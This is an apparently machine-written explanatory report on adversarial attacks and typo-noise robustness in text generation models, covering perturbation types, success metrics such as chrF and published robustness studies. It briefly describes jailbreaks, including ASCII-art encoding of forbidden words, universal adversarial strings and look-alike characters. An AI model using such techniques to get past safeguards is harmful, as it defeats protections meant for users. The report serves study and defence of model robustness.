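# Adversarial attacks on text generation models: how changes to the input make the output wrong, unrelated or harmful

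## How a text generator reads its input, and what counts as an attack

An adversarial attack on a text generation model is a deliberate change to the input that makes the output go wrong. Text generation models are programs that write, such as translation systems, summarisers, dialogue systems and the large language models behind chatbots. The change can be as small as two swapped letters or as large as an added paragraph. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's vocabulary for the field, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that causes a deployed model to misclassify or misbehave.

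Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea of adversarial attacks to theoretical work from 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an efficient way to compute adversarial inputs for neural networks and simpler models. Much of the early work was on images, which an attacker can alter without anyone noticing. Text is harder to work with because changing a word can change the correct answer.

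In this report, a perturbation is any change to an input text, from one character to a full rewording, regardless of who made it or why. An adversarial input is one that someone changed on purpose to make the output go wrong. A change in the output indicates a fault only if it is larger than the change in the input's meaning. Replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" in a sentence, for example, should change its translation. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if a reader would still expect the same answer.

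### From characters to output

In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked several small translation systems. One of their French sentences, "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), is short enough to follow through a model.

A program called the tokenizer cuts the sentence, stored as a row of character codes, into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. Each token is usually a word or a piece of a word. Some of the models in the study used byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in the training text into a new piece, here 30,000 times. The tokenizer normally keeps a frequent word such as "faire" as one token but probably splits a misspelling such as "Puorquoi" into several.

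The model then converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Michel and colleagues trained a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with embeddings of 512 numbers. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings.

This Transformer is a sequence-to-sequence model: one part, six layers deep, reads the French, and another part of the same depth writes the English. The reading layers combine the embeddings, so that the numbers at each position come to depend on the words around it. From the result the writing part computes a logit for every token it could write next, which is simply a score. A standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

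p(token i) = exp(z_i) / sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j

Suppose the first word could only be one of three tokens, "Why", "What" or "How", with logits 6, 4 and 3. Their probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest score, here "Why". It then takes that token as input and computes new logits to pick the next one. The following tokens might be "do", "this", a question mark and a marker that ends the text. Generating text one token at a time, with each new token fed back as input, is called autoregressive generation.

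The large language models behind chatbots generally have no separate part for reading the input. The prompt and reply form a single sequence of tokens, which the model keeps extending. As in models with a separate reading part, the model converts tokens to embeddings, computes logits, chooses a token and feeds it back in as input.

Many systems draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of decoding greedily, so the same prompt can give different replies on different runs. Testing whether a changed comma caused a changed reply therefore requires greedy decoding or enough repeated runs to distinguish the comma's effect from random variation.

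### What the attacker can see, and what the attack is for

A white-box attack uses the model's internal numbers, above all its gradients. A gradient measures how fast and in which direction a chosen score changes when an embedding moves slightly, so an attacker can use it to estimate the effect of thousands of word swaps without trying each one. A black-box attack uses only the model's responses to queries. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attacks more strictly, as those made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and they place a range of gray-box attacks between the two.

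Black-box attackers get different amounts of information, because some services return a score or probability with each answer and others return only the answer. Vassilev and colleagues call the corresponding attacks score-based and decision-based; *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses the terms soft labels and hard labels for the same distinction. A person typing into a chatbot window has only the wording of the reply to go on. Attackers also have to query the target, though sometimes only a few times. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking program on a target model's responses and, within 20 queries, reduced the target's accuracy to 2% on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Results were more mixed when the target generated answers to questions, where the program beat a strong rival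 method in four of six settings. An attacker can also do most of the work without querying the target, by building the attack on a substitute model and then using it on the target.

White-box attacks are worth studying even where no real attacker would have such access, because they come closest to the worst case, the effect of the most damaging perturbation anyone has found. Testing with random typing errors measures the average case, the effect of a typical perturbation. A model can be robust on average and still fail badly in the worst case, so neither measurement can replace the other.

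Aims differ as well as access. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong or merely different. A targeted attack succeeds only if particular words, or a particular text, appear in the output. For programs that sort texts into classes the distinction is tidy: any wrong label will do, or one chosen label must come out. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey, found no such standard for models that write. They list five targeted aims:

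- turn one chosen output token into any other token;
- change every token of the output;
- replace a chosen set of output tokens with another chosen set;
- make chosen tokens appear anywhere in the output;
- find a wrong input that produces a chosen output.

The running example, taken from earlier work, is a plea for help given to an English-to-German translator: "Save me it's over 100°F". The attacker wants the German to contain "22°C". Changing 100 to 102 is enough, and the translation then reports a mild temperature instead of dangerous heat.

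According to Roth and colleagues, untargeted attacks on sequence-to-sequence models are more common than targeted ones. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026) points out that an untargeted attack need not aim for any particular wrong output. This makes untargeted attacks harder to score, because someone has to judge how much worse the new output is. When a question has a single correct answer, researchers simply count flips, which are changes from a correct to an incorrect answer, or the reverse, when only the wording of the question changes.

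### Ways of changing the input

The table shows one invented sentence, "The ferry leaves the north pier at nine on Sundays.", altered in each of the main ways.

| Family | The sentence after the change | What changed | Would a reader expect the same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | The ferry laeves the north pier at nine on Sundays. | Two letters inside "leaves" | Nearly always |
| Invisible or look-alike characters | The fеrry leaves the north pier at nine on Sundays. | The "e" in "ferry" is a Cyrillic letter with the same shape | Yes, since the sentence looks the same |
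| Word substitution | The ferry departs the north pier at nine on Sundays. | "leaves" became "departs" | Here yes; with "reaches" in its place, no |
| Rewording | On Sundays a ferry sails from the north pier at nine. | Word order, grammar and verb | Yes, if the rewording is careful |
| Added text | The ferry leaves the north pier at nine on Sundays. The café sells postcards. | A sentence that has nothing to do with the ferry | To a question about the ferry, yes; a translation has to include the café |

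Character edits often imitate human typing and spelling mistakes. Roth and colleagues describe attacks that replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key or use lists of common misspellings ("acheive"). Other edits substitute characters that look similar, such as a small "l" for a capital "I", "cl" for "d", or an accented letter for a plain one. These tend to be either almost impossible to spot or obvious, depending on the font. The font matters less for invisible characters, such as a zero-width space in the middle of a word.

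The hard part of word substitution is finding candidate words. An attacker who allows any word has the most power but usually produces an ungrammatical sentence. A thesaurus gives true synonyms, but often for the wrong sense of the word. Attackers can also use embeddings, which represent words as numbers, and choose the words whose numbers are closest to the original's. But words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings, and opposites such as "fast" and "slow" or "east" and "west" are used in similar contexts, so they are close together too. Some attackers therefore use embeddings that have been trained further to push such pairs apart. A language model can also suggest words that fit the gap, and Roth and colleagues consider these suggestions better because they take the context into account.

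An attacker can reword a whole sentence at once, or leave the original text unchanged and add something next to it, anything from an irrelevant remark to a string of tokens that no person would write. Some added strings are universal, meaning that the same string damages the output for many different inputs, so an attacker can compute it once and reuse it.

### Kinds of bad output

What comes out can be bad in several ways, and an experiment that looks for one of them may miss the rest.

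- Wrong: the output is on the subject but has an error in it. After two spelling changes to a French sentence that dates something to July 1969, a model trained by Michel and colleagues wrote "This is. in 1969." and lost the month.
- Unrelated: the output has little or no connection with the input. The same model had produced a clumsy but recognisable translation of a sentence about lawsuits. After three words were misspelt it wrote only "de plus.", which is not even English.
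- Containing planted words: the output carries text that the attacker chose, as with "22°C".
- Abusive or harmful: the output is insulting, or gives information that the developer trained the model to withhold. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack that gets round such restrictions a jailbreak. They cite chatbots that refused a request in plain English and complied when the forbidden word arrived as a picture built out of keyboard characters.
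- Endless: the output repeats itself or runs on far past any sensible length. Every token costs another round of computation, so this kind of failure can slow a service down for everyone. The nearest official category is the energy-latency attack, which drives up a model's computing time and its use of electricity.

Unlike wrong or unrelated output, harmful output may be fluent, accurate and exactly what the attacker asked for. A measure of translation quality would not detect the harm, so the studies of jailbreaks use human or automatic judges of harmful content.

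### Why text is not like images

An attacker can change an image's pixel values by amounts too small to see, but there are no such small steps between words like "leaves" and "departs". Michel and colleagues observe that text has no agreed measure of distance to match the ones that image researchers use, and that a reader will generally notice even one changed letter. Look-alike and invisible characters are the exception, because they change the stored character codes but not how the text looks.

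A bigger problem than whether readers notice an edit is whether it changes the meaning. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas an imperceptible edit to a picture cannot turn a cat into a dog. Michel and colleagues give the example of "he's very adversarial" becoming "he's very friendly". A model that translates the new sentence correctly will score badly against the old reference translation, and a careless experimenter will record a successful attack. Even the thermometer example breaks a strict rule that edits must preserve meaning, because 102°F and 100°F are different temperatures and need different translations. The attack still exposes a fault, since 22°C is wrong for both sentences.

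Published attacks that are supposed to preserve a text's meaning change it fairly often. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people film and service reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks. The participants judged whether each review was positive or negative, and their label differed from the original one for 28.14% of the altered reviews. People also disagreed with the original label on about 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for some 17 percentage points of the disagreement. The participants recognised 60.3% of the altered reviews as the work of a computer.

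The attacks varied widely in how often readers still agreed with the original label. For BAE and CLARE, readers agreed only 55.4% of the time, barely above chance. Both attacks take their replacement words from a language model, the source that Roth and colleagues rated highly. Agreement was probably low because a word can fit a gap perfectly and mean the opposite, as when "the film was dull" becomes "the film was superb". With TextFooler, which picks near-synonyms by their embeddings, readers agreed with the original label in 85.9% of cases, close to the 88.78% for untouched reviews. These attacks targeted programs that label reviews, and a review can change a good deal and still deserve the same label. A translation or a summary has to get the details right as well, so the share of edits that change the right answer is probably higher for text generators.

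### A test for attacks: more damage to the output than to the input

Michel and colleagues proposed that an adversarial input should keep the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. They expressed this criterion as two numbers between 0 and 1, and many later studies use it as their starting point.

The first is the source similarity, s_src. It compares the input before and after the perturbation, and it equals 1 if they are identical.

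The second is the relative decrease in output quality, d_tgt. Quality here means the similarity between the model's output and a reference translation written by a person. With "before" and "after" referring to the perturbation,

d_tgt = (quality before − quality after) / quality before

and d_tgt counts as 0 if the quality did not fall. Dividing by the earlier quality makes results comparable across languages. French is easier to translate into English than Czech is, so a French score has further to fall, and the raw drop would make attacks on French look stronger than they are.

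The sum of the two is the success score:

S = s_src + d_tgt

S is above 1 exactly when d_tgt is greater than 1 − s_src, that is, when the output lost more quality than the input lost similarity to the original. This would not happen if the model's output changed only as much as the meaning of its input, so a score above 1 indicates a fault in the model. The lawsuit sentence is an extreme case. The misspelt French kept a similarity of 0.81 and the output lost 0.84 of its quality, so S is 1.65. Leaving a sentence unchanged gives s_src = 1 and d_tgt = 0, a score of exactly 1, so an attack that scores below 1 does worse on this scale than making no change.

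The score is based on the assumption that a small change to the input should lead to a small change in the output. This is reasonable for translation but fails for arithmetic problems, where one new digit in the question rightly changes the entire answer. Michel and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that other tasks need their own measure of output quality, and that classification also needs a different threshold. They also recommend publishing s_src and d_tgt side by side, with S only as a convenience.

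### Measuring similarity: chrF

Both numbers require a measure of how similar two sentences are. People judge this best, but they are slow and expensive. The usual automatic substitute in translation research has long been BLEU, which counts the words and short word sequences that two texts share, and so treats a misspelt word as missing.

chrF counts shared sequences of characters instead. In the standard settings, which Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* documents, it looks at sequences of one to six characters. It computes what share of the sequences in the new text also occur in the reference (precision) and what share of those in the reference also occur in the new text (recall). It then combines the two with extra weight on recall:

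chrF = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Ignoring spaces, "Pourquoi faire cela ?" and its misspelt version "Puorquoi faire cela ?" share all 18 single characters, 14 of the 17 pairs, 13 of the 16 triples, and so on down to 10 of the 13 sequences of six. The average proportion that matches across the six lengths is 0.83. BLEU normally compares sequences of up to four words. Counting the question mark as a word, three of the four words match but the full four-word sequence does not, so the BLEU score is zero without a correction for short sentences.

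Michel and colleagues checked the measures against human ratings. They collected 900 pairs of French sentences, each an original and a version with one to three words changed, and 1,200 pairs of English translations. Two raters scored every pair for similarity of meaning, from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, well written), and a third settled disagreements. chrF correlated with the human scores more closely than BLEU did, at 0.586 against 0.415 in French and 0.497 against 0.357 in English. METEOR, which has access to synonym lists, came between the two, though the difference between METEOR and chrF in English was not statistically significant.

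chrF won that comparison, but 0.586 is a modest correlation: it accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the human scores. The sentence about July 1969 shows what can slip through. By chrF, "This is. in 1969." was no further from the reference than the correct translation had been, so the official damage was zero, although any reader can see that the month has gone.

Newer evidence on chrF is mixed. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports that BLEU correlates weakly or even negatively with human judgement, while chrF performs reliably and often matches measures that rely on trained models. But *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) cites a large 2022 comparison of translation measures, which found that overlap measures, a group that includes chrF, track human ratings poorly and advised researchers to switch to other measures. chrF is a better choice than BLEU for this purpose, but it is still a rough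 measure.

### The strongest attack fails the test

Michel and colleagues used these tools to compare three attacks. Each attack changed three words or word pieces in a sentence using the model's gradients, and they differed only in which replacements they allowed. The unconstrained attack could use anything in the vocabulary, and in one example it turned "Pourquoi" into "construisant" ("building"). The nearest-neighbour attack had to pick from the ten tokens with the closest embeddings, a limit meant to keep the meaning, and in the same example it produced "interrogez" ("interrogate"). The character-swap attack swapped adjacent letters inside a word, giving "Puorquoi", or repeated the last letter if the word was too short to swap.

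For the French-to-English Transformer that reads word pieces, the averages were these:

| Attack | Source similarity, s_src | Loss of output quality, d_tgt | Success, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained word swaps | 0.727 | 0.253 | 0.98 |
| Character swaps | 0.880 | 0.179 | 1.06 |
| Nearest-neighbour words | 0.765 | 0.186 | 0.95 |

The unconstrained attack harmed the output most, cutting translation quality by a quarter, but it fails the test because it damaged the French input even more. The character swaps harmed the output least and are the only attack that passes.

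The pattern holds beyond this one model. The study tests twelve combinations of source language (French, German or Czech), model design (two types) and input unit (whole words or word pieces). Character swaps score between 1.03 and 1.10 in all twelve, while nearest-neighbour words never score above 0.98. Unconstrained swaps pass the threshold of 1 only once, with a score of 1.005.

This comparison has a weakness, which Michel and colleagues partly acknowledge in a footnote. Because chrF counts characters, it is bound to be lenient towards swapped letters. When they used METEOR for the source side instead, the nearest-neighbour inputs were more similar to the originals than the character swaps were in German and Czech, though not in French. chrF was also least reliable for character swaps, where its correlation with human judgement was only 0.383, against about 0.6 for the other two attacks.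 Character swaps pass by at most a tenth of a point. It is safe to conclude that free word swaps often badly distort the source sentence, but the exact ranking of the other two attacks is less certain.

### Other ways to draw the line

Michel's doctoral thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), lists studies that used the framework for other purposes, including one that used its measures as the reward for a program that learns to attack. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) object to the criterion itself in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*. They argue that requiring unchanged meaning rules out too many useful test sentences, and that small edits violate this requirement anyway. In their Chinese example, the word for "huge" becomes "light". The new sentence is still a good test of a translator,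 but the old reference translation no longer applies to it.

One way around this is to do without the reference, by translating the altered sentence from Chinese into English and back, then comparing how much of it survives with how much of the original survives the same round trip. If much less of the altered sentence survives, the Chinese-to-English translator may have failed on it, but the fault could also lie with the English-to-Chinese translator. Lai and colleagues therefore add another round trip that starts from the English output. They attribute the failure to the Chinese-to-English translator only if the text survives that trip, which suggests that the other translator is working properly. The method needs a second model and a task that can be reversed, so it works for translation but not for summarization, since nobody can recover the full article from a summary.

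Some recent work requires only that a rewritten text stay above a minimum similarity to the original. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite English sentences so that they become harder to translate. The average score on COMET, a trained measure of translation quality, fell from 0.63 to 0.48. Their training penalised a rewrite only if its similarity to the original, measured on embeddings of the whole sentence, dropped below 0.70. An earlier version that rewarded closer matches more had led the model to make only minimal edits. Zogaj and colleagues state that faithfulness to the original was not an explicit goal. They do not need it, because the measure they trained against compares each translation with the rewritten sentence. Their method therefore produces a harder translation test,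 but it does not show that a model gives different answers to the same question.

*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses a language model instead of chrF to measure similarity. One model writes the attacks, and another rates each altered sentence from 1 to 10 for similarity to the original. Attempts that score below a set threshold do not count. Raising the threshold keeps the altered text closer to the original but makes a successful attack harder to find. The success rate therefore depends partly on the threshold, and two published rates are comparable only if they are based on comparable similarity standards.

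## Experiments that add random typing errors and word noise

The simplest way to test a text generator is to damage its input at random. An experimenter picks a rule, such as swapping two neighbouring letters in every tenth word, and a program applies it to hundreds or thousands of test questions. The program applies the rule without using the model, so it cannot target the words the answer depends on. The test therefore measures the average loss of quality from such errors rather than the worst case.

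Most rules for adding typing errors swap, drop, add or replace single letters. Harsher rules shuffle all the letters of a word. Word noise can delete "of" and "the", run words together, split them or insert random ones.

### Translation systems in 2017

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested three types of translation system on transcripts of TED talks. One processed single characters, one processed word pieces, and one built its representation of each word from its letters. The researchers swapped one pair of inner letters in every word of four letters or more, replaced one letter per word with one from a neighbouring key, or shuffled all the letters in each word. They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' essays, and substituted them where available, for 40% to 51% of the words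 in the test texts.

The word-piece system scored 34.2 BLEU on clean text when translating from German into English. Its score fell to 10.7 with the real misspellings, 3.4 with the letter swaps, 0.6 with the wrong keys and 0.3 with the shuffled words. The system that built words from letters was the most robust, but its score still fell from 34.8 to 14.0 with real misspellings and to 9.3 with swaps.

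These noise levels are high, since nobody mistypes every long word, but a human reader still copes with them far better than the systems did. Belinkov and Bisk gave a scrambled sentence about a Cambridge study of letter order to a German speaker, who translated it without trouble. The character-based system produced "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten". The word-piece system copied most of the scrambled German into its English output, and the third system's output included unrelated references to crude oil and recycling.

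Google Translate's score on German fell from 38.7 to 18.6 when the input contained real misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk then accepted the top suggestion of Google's spell-checker for each detected mistake, which raised the score only to 25.0. In Czech, where a misspelling often has many plausible corrections, the spell-checker made the result slightly worse.

Word noise could also cause errors in these older systems. *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021) describes a 2018 experiment in which Lee and colleagues inserted random words into source sentences and sometimes got translations unrelated to the input. An extra word changes the source, but the translation should still convey the rest of the sentence.

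*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) found that newer translation models and large language models are far more robust to many kinds of noise than older systems, even when they are no better on clean text. None of the open models in the comparison used techniques designed for robustness, such as the training on artificial errors that had helped in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). The near-total failures seen in 2017 are therefore poor evidence of how a typing error affects a newer model.

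### Simulating a typist in twelve languages

The broadest test of typing errors on large language models is by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They wrote a program, MulTypo, that makes mistakes the way a person at a physical keyboard might. It works in four steps:

1. It multiplies the number of words in the text by the chosen error rate to get the number of typos. A rate of 10% means one typo for every ten words.
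2. It draws a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. A nine-letter word is thus one and a half times as likely to suffer as a four-letter word. After each hit the program halves that word's chances of another.
3. It draws a position in the word, never the first letter, with later letters more likely.
4. It replaces the letter with a horizontal neighbour on the keyboard, deletes it, swaps it with the next one (each 28.25% of the time) or inserts an extra letter (15.25%). It swaps only letters that a touch typist would type with different hands.

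The program does not alter numbers, whether written as digits or words, because a different number would change the right answer. It also does not alter the task instructions.

Volunteers and paid participants judged 30 sentences with typing errors in each language, half from MulTypo and half from a simpler program that didn't account for keyboard layout. In English, they found an average of 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the other 15. The difference was statistically significant in all twelve languages except Arabic.

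Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. Each family had three sizes, from 1 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each size had versions with and without extra training to follow instructions. The languages were Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, English, French, Georgian, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Russian and Tamil, although not every task covered all of them. The five tasks were language inference, reading comprehension, general-knowledge questions, school arithmetic and translation. Each model saw three worked examples before every question, and the researchers added errors at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%.

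Scores fell as the error rate rose, in all three model families and on all five tasks. For the instruction-trained Qwen models, arithmetic scores fell from around 40 on clean text to around 27 at the 70% rate. At the 10% rate, their reading comprehension scores dropped from over 50 to around 45, while their language inference scores hardly changed. Extra worked examples raised scores but didn't narrow the gap between clean and misspelt text. Instruction training didn't narrow it either. Arithmetic scores for Gemma's instruction-trained models fell from about 48 to 33 at the 40% rate.

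The effect also depended on the input language. At the 10% rate, averaged over all tasks, Qwen lost 5.6% of its score in English but 17.5% in Bengali. Gemma lost 11.9% in Russian, a widely used language, and gained 2% in English. Typos harmed translation from English less than translation into English.

### Why worked solutions suffer more than labels

Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification. A plausible explanation is that a model makes a single choice when it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the intact words usually carry enough of the meaning. A misspelling that breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens may do no harm if the neighbouring words make the intended word obvious. The solution to an arithmetic problem, however, depends on every quantity and relation in it, and a mistake in any step usually spoils the final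 answer. For example, if typos lowered a model's chance of getting each step right from 95% to 90%, and the steps failed independently, accuracy would fall by five points on a one-step problem but from 77% to 59% on a five-step problem.

Raw scores exaggerate the contrast between arithmetic and inference. The two best-known figures for Qwen, a 13-point fall in arithmetic and almost none in inference, were measured at different error rates. A smaller experiment in the same study allows a fairer comparison. It tested one instruction-trained Gemma model with 4 billion parameters in English, German, French and Hindi.

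| Task | Score at 10% typos | Score at 70% typos | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 55.8 | 43.2 | about 33 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 61.9 | 25 |
| General knowledge | 43.4 | 31.3 | 25 |
| Arithmetic | 53.8 | 38.8 | about 0 |
| Translation | 35.4 | 29.7 | no equivalent |

This Gemma model lost 15 points on arithmetic and nearly 13 on inference. Guessing among three labels gets a third of them right, so its inference score started only about 22 points above chance, and it lost more than half of that margin. Its arithmetic score fell by 28%. By this measure, inference suffered more than arithmetic. Qwen's result at 10% suggests that classification tolerates a low rate of typos, but at high rates, much of its apparent robustness may be due to lucky guesses.

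Translation lost the smallest share of its score in the table, about 16%, even though it is a generative task, so the results also don't support a simple split between tasks that involve writing text and tasks that involve choosing an answer. A garbled word in a translation task usually makes only one word of the output wrong, whereas misreading one relation in an arithmetic problem can make the whole answer wrong.

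The source of the errors can matter as much as their number. At the 70% rate, the same Gemma model scored 38.8 on arithmetic with MulTypo's errors, 16.4 with real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and 12.0 with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. MulTypo's errors did the least damage on every task at that rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because training text contains many realistic typos. The Wikipedia collection also includes some replacements of a word by one with a different meaning, so part of the loss there does not reflect a weakness in the model. Two studies that both report "70% noise" may therefore have run very different tests.

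The collection comes from Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. They used it to test nine models on three classification-type tasks in six languages. The average performance gap between clean and misspelt text was only 2.3 to 4.3 points.

In Japanese, one typing error can garble a whole word before the text reaches the model, because most people type in Roman letters that software converts into Japanese characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, give the example of "sanka", which the software turns into the word for participation. If it is typed as "sanak", the software produces nonsense. They tested eleven models on 384 multiple-choice questions to which they had applied five kinds of error. Transposed and wrong keys consistently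 lowered accuracy, while wide-format letters, English words half converted into Japanese, and wrong words with the same pronunciation did relatively little harm. A human reader would also struggle most to undo the keystroke errors, so a loss of accuracy on them is weaker evidence of a fault in the model than a loss on "nosie" for "noise".

### Newer models and open-ended answers

Multiple-choice tests cover little of what people ask chatbots to do. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran MulTypo on prompts for four models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and included three tests with free-form answers. In MT-Bench, another model, GPT-4o, graded short conversations for quality. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4o compared each answer with a prepared one and picked the better. IFEval uses fixed rules to check whether the output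 follows precise instructions. The table gives scores on clean English and at the 70% error rate.

| Model | Conversation (MT-Bench) | Preferred to prepared answer (AlpacaFarm) | Instructions obeyed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.40 → 4.18 | 92% → 91% | 78% → 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.11 → 3.87 | 79% → 71% | 75% → 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.66 → 3.14 | 45% → 39% | 57% → 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.54 → 3.07 | 68% → 56% | 56% → 38% |

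With seven typos for every ten words, GPT-5.2's conversation score fell by only 5%, and its answers to general requests were almost as likely to win as before. But its score on precise instructions fell by a third. This fits the arithmetic results, since typos do the most damage when success depends on exact details of the input.

Some of the 25-point loss on IFEval, however, probably comes from typos that change what an instruction asks for. Some IFEval instructions require a particular keyword or closing phrase. If a typo lands on that text, a model that copies it faithfully fails a check written for the original spelling.

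*Brittlebench*, by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), carefully checks whether the noise removes information needed to answer the question. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and open models with typos and four kinds of word noise: deleted function words, merged words, split words and extra spaces. Their program did not add typos to equations. A judge model compared 2,400 altered questions with the originals and found only five that had lost necessary information. One type of failure was a split or altered "greater than". Three human experts labelled a sample and agreed with the judge in 94% of cases.

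Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by roughly 2% when each word had a 50% chance of being altered. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering improved its accuracy but made it only slightly more robust. Across six tests, the average loss from typos, deleted function words and extra spaces fell from 2.79 points to 2.38.

### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

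In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med on medical questions, where a changed answer could matter more than on a quiz. They used 61 cancer cases with patients' questions and 147 health questions from Reddit. In some copies, text-editing rules added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed all letters to lower or upper case. A language model rewrote other copies to sound uncertain or dramatic, or to change or remove the patient's gender.

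A small Llama model extracted from each reply whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or receive a clinical resource. The models that wrote the replies chose their words partly at random, so Gourabathina and colleagues also sampled several replies to each unaltered message and counted only the changes in advice beyond that variation. The table shows these excess changes, in percentage points, for whether the patient should manage the problem at home.

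| Change to the message | Advice changed | Newly told to manage at home | Newly and wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Typing errors changed the advice about as often as extra spaces did, but most of the additional changes seem to have been towards more care. Lower-case text mostly shifted the advice towards less care. In the last column, "wrongly" means that the advice contradicted a clinician's advice, which was available for only some of the messages. After extra spaces were added, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

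The dramatic tone had the largest effect, but this effect is also the hardest to interpret, because the rewritten messages were longer and a doctor might reasonably respond to how worried a patient sounds. A typo or double space doesn't justify different treatment, so the typo and spacing results are better evidence of a fault, even though the effects were smaller.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested how accurately models diagnosed 1,333 altered case descriptions, with the facts presented either all at once or through simulated conversations. Typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by 6.5% to 7.5%, depending on the format. The other changes, including writing everything in capitals, lowered it by similar amounts. The tested models are now old and the sample of patient messages is small, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer systems.

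### Do larger models lose less?

Zhao and colleagues report the loss at a 10% error rate as a share of each model's clean score, averaged over tasks and languages. Converting those shares back into points leads to a different conclusion.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
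| Qwen | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

Relative to their clean scores, the large Gemma and OLMo models lose less than half as much as the small ones. In points, the large and small models lose nearly the same amount, and the large Qwen model loses more than the small one. The smaller relative losses of the large models come almost entirely from their higher clean scores. However, comparing points favors small models, because a model that already scores close to guessing cannot fall much further.

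Romanou and colleagues also found a modest advantage for larger models when losses were measured in points. For each of six multiple-choice tests, they took the loss from the most damaging word-level change, then averaged the six losses. Qwen's average loss fell from 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters to 7.5 at 32 billion, and Llama 3.1's from 9.4 points at 8 billion to 7.1 at 70 billion. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points. GPT-5 lost 9.3, as much as the smallest Qwen, though it ran with its internal reasoning set to the minimum. *LANTERN* (2026) found no dependable link between size and resistance to typos. Accuracy fell steadily on MMLU as errors increased, but showed no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

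The tests by Liu and colleagues gave mixed results on whether stronger models lose fewer points. On school arithmetic at the 70% rate, the strongest models lost about 5 to 7 points and the weaker ones 18 to 19, but on IFEval, GPT-5.2 lost the most points of all four models. A better model is usually still the better choice for misspelt input because it starts from a higher score, though its size alone doesn't guarantee a smaller drop.

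### What an average leaves out

Average accuracy can fall only slightly even when many individual answers change, because some wrong answers become right when the wording changes. If 6% of answers go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by two percentage points, although one answer in ten has changed.

Romanou and colleagues measure this instability. If a model correctly answers a share q of a question's altered versions, the variance for that question is q(1 − q), which is zero when the model is always right or always wrong and peaks at 0.25 when it is right half the time. They average this value over all questions and divide it by the total variance of right and wrong answers. The result was roughly half for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Both figures cover every change in the study, including rewordings and added punctuation,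 and may include some random variation between runs.

Random errors are a good test of everyday reliability if they resemble what users actually type, but a poor test of resistance to an attacker. Suppose that a question has 200 possible single-letter edits, and one of them makes the model answer wrongly. One random edit has a 0.5% chance of exposing the fault, and even 100 independent draws miss it about 61% of the time. An attacker who can query the model freely can find it by trying all 200.

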